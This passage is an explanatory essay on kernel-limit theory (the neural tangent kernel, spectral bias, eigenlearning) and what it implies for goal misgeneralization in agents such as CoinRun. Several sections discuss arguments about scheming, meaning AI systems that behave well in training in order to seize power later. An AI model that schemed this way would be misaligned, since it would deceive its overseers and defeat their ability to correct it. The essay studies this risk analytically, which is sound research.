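# What the spectral and simplicity biases of kernel limits say about which goals training selects

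## What does it mean to ask which goal training selects?

The inductive bias of a training procedure is whatever leads it to produce one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Every method that learns from examples has such a bias, because a finite set of examples never determines what to do in the cases it leaves out. Inductive bias matters to AI safety because an AI system may behave as its designers intended throughout training and then competently pursue something else in new circumstances, and how likely this is depends largely on that bias. People who disagree about the likelihood have turned to the mathematical theory of kernel limits, which can be used to calculate the inductive bias of very wide neural networks.

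### What the training data leave open

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions. The notation $f_\theta(x)$ denotes the network's output on an input $x$, where $\theta$ is the full list of parameters. A choice of $\theta$ fixes the output on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried.

Training begins with random parameters. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples fall from the desired ones, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

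$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, hence the common name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning the data come from an agent acting in an environment, and the updates raise its expected reward instead of lowering an error. The agent's policy, meaning the function from what it observes to what it does, is again a network with parameters.

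The loss contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can both do well in training and still behave differently on new inputs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the setting training reaches depends on the inductive bias and on accidents such as the random starting parameters.

An experiment with addition illustrates how much room this leaves. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, cite work in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set held 992 problems. The network could give any of the 19,999 answers on each of the other 99,999,008 pairs without affecting its training loss, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions fit the data perfectly.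 Nearly all of them are useless for addition, yet the network generalized to problems outside the training set. We can therefore infer very little about whether training will produce a bad outcome from the mere fact that the data allow one.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the addition problem, the inductive bias happened to agree with what people wanted. The best-known case where it did not comes from CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with hazards in between. Touching a hazard ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

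In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They saw that this layout makes the goal of getting the coin indistinguishable from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

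Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* as part of a paper promoting their company's own remedy. Their standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy of moving right with random jumps picked it up in 55.50% by bumping into it. They attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they describe the agent hopping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, a policy that could not see the coin, and their agent also missed the coin less often than the baseline did.

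Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably at test time, and randomizing more levels helped further. One reader commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early write-up of the project, read its plot as showing a threefold drop in the failure. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the randomization increased.

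In CoinRun, displacing the coin on 2% of training levels was enough to dislodge the habit of running right, which is surprising given a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). If the return on every level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the return, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere has an average shortfall of at most $\alpha$, because it loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest. Training that stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return may therefore stop at that policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In CoinRun $\alpha$ was 0.02. If an agent that ignores the coin collects about 55% of the displaced coins by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy did, its average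 shortfall would have been about 0.009, less than 1% of the available reward.

The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible; Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias. The data did not determine the goal either, even with about 2,000 randomized levels in which the coin was displaced, because countless policies fetch the coin in those levels and ignore it in others. The agents mostly learned to fetch the coin, though the data alone did not require it.

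Other results suggest that the bias is stronger in some tasks than in others. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their *coinrun videos* show it going after the coin wherever it is. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agent in a maze game, a mouse looking for cheese, kept heading for the upper right corner until the region where the cheese could appear had grown quite large.

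jbkjr and Langosco conjecture that training selected running right because it is simple in terms of the agent's actions, since the agent only has to keep moving right. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and another maze experiment shows how poorly such intuitions predict other cases. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line was offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to think of an everyday sense of "simple" that would have predicted color over shape.

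### Two senses of "goal"

Researchers call what happened in CoinRun goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That failure was not goal misgeneralization, because the agent was not acting competently. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it pursues some goal with how probable it is if it follows an arbitrary rule. They call the behavior goal misgeneralization when the path is more probable if the agent pursues a goal and the reward is low. In a grid-world test, their method gave a path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed and an aimless path a probability of 0.0674.

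On this definition, a goal is a summary of behavior. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their version does not require the model to represent its goal internally. In the other sense of the word, a goal is a component of the network that encodes an objective, which the rest of the network works to achieve. Carlsmith describes a picture of this sort, in which a "goal slot" is separate from a "goal-achieving engine" and its contents could be swapped without disturbing the engine. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily basic. They defend the opposite view, "goal reductionism", on which a system learns many habits tied to particular situations and people then describe the pattern as a goal.

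Even in CoinRun, an agent can have different goals in the two senses. The agent's network has two outputs, an "actor" that picks the next move and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is to come. The critic is the nearest thing in the system to a stored objective. Over 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate rose near the end of the level and that a visible coin made no significant difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases. The critic's values would suggest the goal "be at the wall", whereas the goal suggested by the agent's behavior is "move right".

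Belrose and Pope make the same point with an imaginary hospital planner. It uses a language model to generate a number of operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. The selection component has a simple objective, to avoid lawsuits. But the planner's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to generate and on the classifier's mistakes. Belrose and Pope expect that a search over very many plans would turn up absurd ones, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. The example shows only that an internal objective does not always describe the behavior of the whole system.

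The distinction determines how much one must still prove when arguing from kernel theory. The theory ranks functions from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same rank, even if they compute it by different internal means.

### Scheming, and two arguments that training produces it

The CoinRun agent does not deceive anyone, but *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more worrying possibility, that an advanced AI might understand how its developers are training it and perform well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and much of the literature calls it deceptive alignment. More loosely, a schemer behaves well in training as a means to a different goal. Shah and colleagues note that a schemer and a model that does its task as intended may behave identically throughout training, so even a flawless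 reward signal does not favor either one. In that respect scheming poses the same problem as CoinRun, except that a schemer waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a model with property X because more of the possible models have X than lack it. Carlsmith's version starts from the premise that, if performing well in training helps an AI gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, whereas the non-scheming goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. He considers this a reason for concern and estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training on long, varied tasks would produce a schemer, assuming the AI is goal-directed, somewhat above human level and aware of its situation. He also warns that comparing numbers of goals can mislead if it ignores how strongly training pushes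 against some of them. Belrose and Pope reject the inference outright because they see no justification for treating the possibilities as equally likely.

A simplicity argument runs from the premise that "models with property X can be simpler" to the conclusion that training will probably produce X. In the case of scheming, so many goals could motivate it that some of them should be very simple, and SGD is supposed to favor simple solutions. Carlsmith grants that a schemer's goal may be simpler "in some sense" but gives the argument little weight on its own, and he guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. The argument also works only if schemers' goals are simple by the same measure of simplicity that SGD favors.

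### From kernels to goals

Both arguments depend on how strongly training favors some functions over others, which neither establishes but kernel limits can help describe. The post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, written in a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, opens with the observation that only the network's prior preferences could have determined whether the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin or the end of the level. It then raises the question of which notion of simplicity would capture those preferences. Program length does not, because a few lines of code can check whether a string contains an odd number of ones, yet neural networks have difficulty learning that function.

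The question has an exact answer for very wide networks. Training them with a squared-error loss amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts from the labels of similar training inputs. The kernel also assigns a probability density to every way of labeling a set of inputs, so one can take two different ways of extending the same training labels to new inputs and compute which has the higher density. Few other settings in deep learning allow this. However, according to the post, a question like whether a network is deceptive is very hard to state in terms of the kernel.

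Belrose and Pope argue in two sentences that a bias in neural networks counts against scheming. Networks, they write, favor functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas scheming requires a dramatic change of behavior in response to subtle cues. Written out in full, an inference of this kind has four steps, and it is no more reliable than the weakest of them.

1. Kernel bias: in the limit of great width, the kernel of a given architecture favors some functions over others, and for common architectures it favors smooth ones.
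2. The bias of real networks: networks of finite width, which change their internal representations as they learn, share that preference. The CoinRun agent is already some distance from the theory, since it learned from rewards and from data that its own behavior generated.
3. Bias over behavior on new inputs: the preference among functions discriminates between the particular behaviors in dispute. For CoinRun, one would have to show that running right is the smoother function of the pixels on the screen. That "go right" is a shorter phrase than "go to the coin, wherever it is" proves nothing.
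4. Bias over goals: the favored behavior amounts to having one goal and not another. If a goal is a summary of behavior, this step is mostly a matter of description, though the summary has to cover the situations that matter, including the rare ones in which a schemer would act. If a goal is a component, the step needs a further premise about which internal mechanisms produce the behavior, and the kernel, which ranks only functions, cannot provide it.

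## Why do very wide networks learn smooth functions first?

A very wide network learns smooth functions first because nearby inputs have nearly the same parameter gradient. A training step that corrects the output at one input therefore moves the outputs at neighboring inputs in the same direction. This quickly removes errors that neighbors share. Errors that alternate in sign between neighbors mostly cancel in the update, so they shrink much more slowly. In the limit of infinite width, this effect can be calculated exactly, which gives the kernel bias that the four-step inference starts from.

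### A kernel made of gradients

A network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually adds a constant called a bias term (unrelated to inductive bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. Most work on kernel limits uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A layer's width is the number of units in it.

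Suppose that training moves the parameters only slightly from their initial values $\theta_0$. A first-order Taylor expansion then describes the network well:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, but it is still a nonlinear function of the input $x$. Now take the squared loss over $n$ training examples,

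$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent. The step shifts the parameters by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)$. Putting this shift into the expansion gives the change in the output at any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

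The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is the dot product of the two gradients. When $K(x,x_i)$ is large, correcting an error at $x_i$ also changes the output at $x$ a lot.

For some networks the infinite-width kernel has a simple formula. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give it for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms. If the inputs have length 1 and $u$ is the cosine of the angle between two of them, then

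$$K(u)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Bigl[2u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Bigr].$$

The kernel equals 2 when the inputs coincide, about 0.94 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.32 when they are at a right angle, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A training step on one input therefore changes the output 47% as much at an input 60 degrees away as at the input itself, and 16% as much at an input at a right angle.

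### Why the kernel stays fixed

In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the parameters change, so the kernel also changes during training and the calculation above holds for only one step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training at infinite width when each layer's weighted sum is divided by the square root of the number of terms.

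The reason is easiest to see with a single hidden layer of $m$ units. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum, the gradient with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The kernel adds up about $m$ products of two such gradients, so it is of order 1 for any $m$. Training can therefore change the output as much as the labels require while moving each weight only by order $1/\sqrt m$. As $m$ grows, the units and their gradients hardly change during training. The kernel also stops depending on the random draw of the initial weights, because it averages over so many units.

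Jacot and colleagues proved that, in fully connected networks of any depth, the kernel at initialization converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. They also proved that the kernel stays at that limit over any fixed stretch of time during training with a squared loss. Their proof takes the layers to infinite width one after another and assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. They remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary, and their experiments used ReLU.

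Networks of finite width approach the limit at a known rate. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that when the learning rate is below a threshold, a sufficiently wide network stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its linearized version throughout training, where $n$ here is the width. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and measured how much the kernel changed. As width increased, the relative change shrank at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and nearly as fast as $1/n$. Jacot and colleagues found that over 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000.

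The theorem replaces a complicated loss surface with a convex one, which has no bad local minima where training could get stuck. Partly for this reason, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) ranks the theory among the most successful tools for analyzing how networks train and generalize. But the theorem assumes that a network's units hardly change during training, which would prevent the network from learning new features, and practical networks may violate this assumption.

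### Each error pattern shrinks at its own rate

With the kernel fixed, one can solve the training process exactly. Let $r(t)$ be the list of errors $f(x_i)-y_i$ on the training inputs at time $t$, and let $\mathbf K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. For very small steps, the update rule becomes

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\mathbf K\,r.$$

The matrix has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, which are patterns over the training inputs that the matrix multiplies by a number without changing their shape: $\mathbf K v_i=\lambda_i v_i$. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and each pattern evolves independently of the others:

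$$v_i\cdot r(t)=e^{-\lambda_i t}\;v_i\cdot r(0).$$

Reducing a pattern to 5% of its initial size takes a time of $\ln(20)/\lambda_i$, or about $3/\lambda_i$, so a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long.

Two training inputs 10 degrees apart are enough to show the preference for smoothness. The ReLU kernel above is 2 between each input and itself and 1.915 between the two. One eigenvector is an equal error on both outputs, with eigenvalue $2+1.915=3.915$, and the other is equal and opposite errors, with eigenvalue $2-1.915=0.085$. The network therefore learns the average of the two labels about 46 times faster than it learns the difference between them. This ratio grows as the inputs move closer together.

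Jacot and colleagues tested the exponential law on images of handwritten digits. They trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output by a single eigenvector, so in theory the error should shrink along a straight line. Wider networks stayed closer to that line. The narrower networks converged faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to the growth of their kernels during training.

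### Where training ends

If training continues until the errors on the training set vanish, the output at a new input $x$ is

$$f_\infty(x)=k(x,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}y+\Bigl[f_0(x)-k(x,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}f_0(X)\Bigr],$$

where $X$ is the list of training inputs, $y$ the list of labels, $k(x,X)$ the list of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $f_0$ the function that the network computed before training. When the initial output is zero, only the first term remains, which is the formula for kernel regression.

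This endpoint matters more for the question of what training selects than the speed of getting there. Of all the functions that fit the training labels, kernel regression picks the one with the smallest norm. Write a function as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, the counterparts of eigenvectors for functions defined on all inputs, with coefficients $a_i$. Its squared norm is then

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

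Training ends at the function that fits the data with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty weights each eigenfunction by $1/\lambda_i$. Jacot and colleagues note that, equivalently, the kernel regression solution is the most probable function, given the labels, under a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the NTK. So a function with a large component along an eigenfunction of small eigenvalue has both a high penalty and a low probability.

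The bracketed term depends on the network's random initial weights. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a draw from a known probability distribution over functions, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), so one can compute how much trained networks vary around the kernel regression solution. Lee and colleagues point out that if gradient descent trains only the last layer, the trained networks follow a posterior, the distribution obtained by using the data to update a prior by Bayes' rule. When it trains all the layers, the resulting distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

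### Waves on the circle and the sphere

The eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and on the distribution $p(x)$ of the inputs. They are the solutions of

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx'=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

and when the training set is large, the eigenvectors of the matrix $\mathbf K$ are close to the eigenfunctions evaluated at the training inputs.

Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Take the wave $\cos(k\theta)$, which completes $k$ oscillations in one turn. Since the kernel is symmetric, averaging the wave against it gives

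$$\int K(\theta-\theta')\cos(k\theta')\,d\theta'=\cos(k\theta)\int K(s)\cos(ks)\,ds.$$

Integrating a sine or cosine wave against the kernel returns the same wave multiplied by a number. These waves, the Fourier modes, are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each one's eigenvalue is the amount of that frequency in the kernel. The kernel is a broad bump around zero angle. A slow wave keeps the same sign under most of the bump, so its eigenvalue is large, while a fast wave changes sign many times under it and mostly cancels, so its eigenvalue is small.

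On a sphere in higher dimensions, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. They are polynomials in the coordinates and are mutually orthogonal on the sphere. Their degree corresponds to frequency, with constants at degree 0, linear functions at degree 1 and quadratic functions at degree 2. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, which on circles and spheres are usually the low-frequency ones.

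### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues on the circle exactly for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, of which they trained only the weights going into the hidden layer. For frequencies above 1, with bias terms, the eigenvalues are

$$\frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}\ \text{ for odd } k,\qquad \frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \text{ for even } k,$$

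which for large $k$ are practically the same. If eigenvalues fell exactly as $1/k^2$, a wave of frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1. The actual ratio is about 217, because the eigenvalue at frequency 1 is larger than the general pattern would suggest. Between frequencies 10 and 100 the ratio is 103.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue without bias terms | Eigenvalue with bias terms | Learning time with bias terms (frequency 1 = 1) | Time under an exact $1/k^2$ law |
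|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.011 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0077 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0041 | 56 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | 217 | 100 |

The zeros in the second column arise because a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms cannot represent odd frequencies above 1. Basri and colleagues sampled 51 points from $\cos(3\theta)$ and fitted a network of 2,000 hidden units to them by adjusting only the output weights. The network matched every point with a combination of even frequencies but was badly wrong between the points. It did not fail this way on $\cos(4\theta)$, although that function is less smooth. A kernel favors functions with large eigenvalues, and smoothness is a good guide to the eigenvalues only for some architectures.

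The predicted training times held up well in experiments. Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves until the error had fallen to 5% of its initial value, and estimated how the training time grew with the frequency $k$. The theory predicts growth as $k^2$. They measured an exponent of 1.94 for the shallow network with bias terms, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and 2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The exponent was 2.34 when they replaced the squared loss with the cross-entropy loss common in classification, which the theory does not cover. The results are encouraging for networks of modest width, though the targets were pure waves on a circle, the case that suits the theory best.

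The eigenvalues fall more steeply when the input has more dimensions. Bietti and Mairal found that when both layers are trained without bias terms, the nonzero eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$ for large $k$, where $p$ is the number of input coordinates. This gives $k^{-2}$ on the circle and $k^{-3}$ on an ordinary sphere, where Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13. If gradient descent trains only the last layer, the eigenvalues fall faster, at least as fast as $k^{-p-2}$.

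The $k^{-p}$ rule does not apply to low degrees in many dimensions. With 100 coordinates, it would seem to imply that a quadratic function takes $2^{100}$ times as long to learn as a linear one. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the eigenvalues that shrinks only by a factor of $d$ with each additional degree, when the dimension $d$ of the sphere is much larger than the degree. Expanding Bietti and Mairal's kernel in powers of $u$ gives a similar factor, with the quadratic eigenvalue about 106 times smaller than the linear one for 100 coordinates. Cao and colleagues also proved that a network of limited width learns the components with large eigenvalues at the predicted rates, even if it is too narrow to fit the rest of the data.

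How smooth a low-norm function must be depends on the activation function. For ReLU networks with both layers trained, Bietti and Mairal showed that even functions of norm 1 can be arbitrarily steep in places. Their outputs at two inputs a small distance $s$ apart can differ by order $\sqrt s$, which is much larger than $s$. With softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, the output of a function of norm 1 changes by at most about 1.75 times the distance between the inputs. Belrose and Pope cite a bias toward smooth functions as evidence against scheming, but a low norm under the ReLU kernel does not rule out sharp changes, even though they increase the norm more than gentle ones. Bietti and Mairal add that networks of finite width lie outside the kernel's space of functions and may be less smooth than functions in that space away from the training data.

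### What a limited number of examples can teach

The exponential law describes errors on the training inputs. Given enough time, all of these errors vanish, even those along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues. But the network may still have learned nothing that carries over to new inputs, as in the fit to $\cos(3\theta)$. We need a separate calculation to find what the network can learn from $n$ examples.

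Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of a target function $f$, scaled so that its mean square over the inputs is 1, as its average overlap with the function $\hat f$ that kernel regression produces from $n$ examples of it:

$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathbb E\,\langle f,\hat f\,\rangle .$$

The average is over possible training sets. An eigenfunction's learnability ranges from 0, when kernel regression learns none of it, to 1, when kernel regression recovers it completely. Their main theorem is that for any complete set of mutually orthogonal functions, such as the eigenfunctions, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$. With a ridge penalty, which stops the fit from matching the labels exactly, the sum is less than $n$. Changing the kernel can therefore redistribute learnability among the functions but cannot raise the total above $n$. Raising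 one eigenvalue can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and can only decrease that of the others.

They illustrate the theorem with a circle of 10 points. Each of the 10 eigenfunctions in turn is the target for a regression on $n$ of the points. The 10 learnabilities sum to exactly $n$ for kernel regression, whatever the depth and activation function, and to approximately $n$ for wide networks trained normally.

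How the budget is distributed follows from a second formula,

$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{where } \kappa \text{ solves }\ \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=n,$$

and $\delta$ is the size of the ridge penalty. The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold that falls as the number of examples rises. An eigenfunction with an eigenvalue ten times the threshold has a learnability of 0.91, and one with a tenth of the threshold has 0.09. Components of the target that are far below the threshold raise the test error just as random noise in the labels would. Simon and colleagues call this part of their derivation nonrigorous, since it treats the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables, an assumption that they and others have supported by experiment. Their results agree with those of Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020),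 in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, who had reached an estimate of the test error by the replica method, a heavier technique from statistical physics.

A sphere in 100 dimensions has 100 independent linear harmonics, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones. If the inputs are uniform and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, all harmonics of a given degree have the same learnability. Because the learnabilities of all harmonics sum to at most $n$, the number of training examples, each one is at most $n$ divided by the number of harmonics of that degree. With 1,000 examples, the learnability of any quadratic harmonic is at most 0.20 and that of any cubic harmonic at most 0.006.

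The product of the first three coordinates, $x_1x_2x_3$, is a cubic harmonic with a short formula. Someone who suspected that the answer depended on three coordinates could find it from a few examples. With 1,000 examples, kernel regression does hardly better than always answering zero. By a bound that Simon and colleagues prove, its average test error is at least 98.8% as large. To learn the function well, it needs roughly as many examples as there are cubic harmonics, on the order of 170,000. This limit holds for every kernel of this type, so changing the depth, the activation function or the training time cannot remove it as long as the kernel stays fixed and treats all directions alike.

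For Bietti and Mairal's kernel and 1,000 examples, the formula with $\kappa$ gives a learnability of about 0.94 for linear functions and 0.12 for quadratic ones. With 10,000 examples, the learnability of quadratic functions rises to about 0.74. For cubic functions it stays at zero because this kernel has no bias terms.

Spectral bias therefore has two sources, which can operate separately. A network can miss some patterns because training stopped before it had time to fit them, and others because it had too few examples, which further training would not fix. The shortage of examples is usually more relevant to questions such as which goal a fully trained agent will pursue in new situations, since developers do not have to stop early but always have a finite training set.

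### The order of learning in ordinary networks

Networks that were not set up to match the kernel limit have also learned low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 80,000 steps on the full data set, so that the random choice of batches could not affect the outcome. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and they averaged the results over 10 runs with different random phases.

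The network learned the waves in order of frequency, lowest first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the wave of frequency 5 to 1 for the wave of frequency 50. The fastest wave then contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest, so a procedure that removed the largest errors first would have started with it. The experiment is good evidence that the order of learning does not depend on kernel theory's more extreme assumptions. It does not test the $1/k^2$ law, which Basri and colleagues checked separately.

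In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues shifted a trained network's parameters in 100 random directions. The high-frequency parts of the function deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts. They infer that the parameter settings that express high frequencies occupy a small volume and need precise tuning. Counting arguments depend on how many parameter settings produce a function, and this result is evidence about that quantity, but only near one solution.

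Frequencies are hard to measure in hundreds of dimensions, so the experiment with real images was indirect. It used images of two kinds of handwritten digit, with a wave added to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's best performance on clean validation data, and did more harm as its amplitude grew. High-frequency noise of the same amplitude made little difference, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it fitted the noise. In a related test with a different noise pattern, the network matched the clean labels at around the 200th iteration and then moved away from them as it fitted the noise.

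Basri and colleagues showed what the bias does where there are no data by training a deep network on points from a curve with a gap in it. The network bridged the gap with a larger swing than the short, direct line a person would probably have drawn, and the swing contained less high-frequency content. Even in one dimension, "the smoothest function that fits" can differ from the continuation that looks natural to people.

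### Labels do not affect the ranking

The eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs, but not on the labels. The architecture and the inputs therefore fix the ranking of functions before training starts, and the labels determine only how much of each eigenfunction the target contains.

The ranking can change a lot with the inputs. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belonged to a nearly constant function, which a wide network would therefore learn about 42 times faster than the next. The other two separated the digits along directions specific to those images, which would be of no use for photographs. Other kinds of input, such as strings of bits, require a different definition of frequency.

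Rahaman and colleagues showed that how easily a network learns high frequencies depends on how the data lie in the input space. They took a target with frequencies from 20 to 200 along a closed curve, sampled it at 1,000 points, and varied the curve from a circle to a flower shape with many petals, keeping the target the same as a function of position along the curve. The network learned the high frequencies more easily when the curve had more petals. A function that varies slowly across the plane can rise and fall many times along a curve that winds back and forth. So a function can be rough in terms of the quantity people care about, such as position along the curve, but smooth in terms of the coordinates the network receives.

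Architecture has a similar effect. Adding bias terms makes $\cos(3\theta)$, which was unlearnable, fairly easy to learn. Bietti and Mairal proved that for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, the kernel treats an image and a slightly shifted or deformed copy of it as similar, so functions whose output is unaffected by such changes become easier to learn.

For a given architecture and set of inputs, however, the choice of labels doesn't change how hard a function is to learn. Suppose a designer trained two very wide networks on the same game screens and rewarded one for reaching a coin and the other for reaching a wall, with the reward expressed as labels to fit. Both would have the same kernel and the same eigenfunctions. If "go to the coin" were a function of the pixels that is hard to learn, the network could learn it only by seeing more examples,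 however consistently the labels pointed to it. Placing the coin elsewhere on some of the screens, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun, changes the inputs as well as the labels, and therefore changes the eigenfunctions.

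## Is a smooth function the same as a simple one?

Smooth functions are often simple, but not always. Some functions with very short descriptions are hard for a wide network to learn, and some with no short description are easy. People who argue about an AI's goals usually call a goal simple if it takes few words or lines of code to specify. A kernel's bias toward smooth functions supports their arguments only to the extent that smooth functions are also simple in this sense.

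The standard measure of brevity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No algorithm can compute it in general, and changing the programming language can change its value, but only by up to a constant that is the same for all strings. Functions of bits are convenient for comparing it with smoothness because we can write out each function in full as a string of outputs and calculate the kernel's eigenfunctions exactly.

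### Parities take the place of waves

Let each input $x$ be a list of $d$ entries, each either $+1$ or $-1$. A parity function multiplies together the entries in some subset $S$ of the positions:

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

When each entry of an input is $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a subset $S$ of the entries is $+1$ if $S$ contains an even number of $-1$s and $-1$ otherwise. The parity's degree is the size of $S$. Every function on these inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. For example, the majority vote of three entries is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$.

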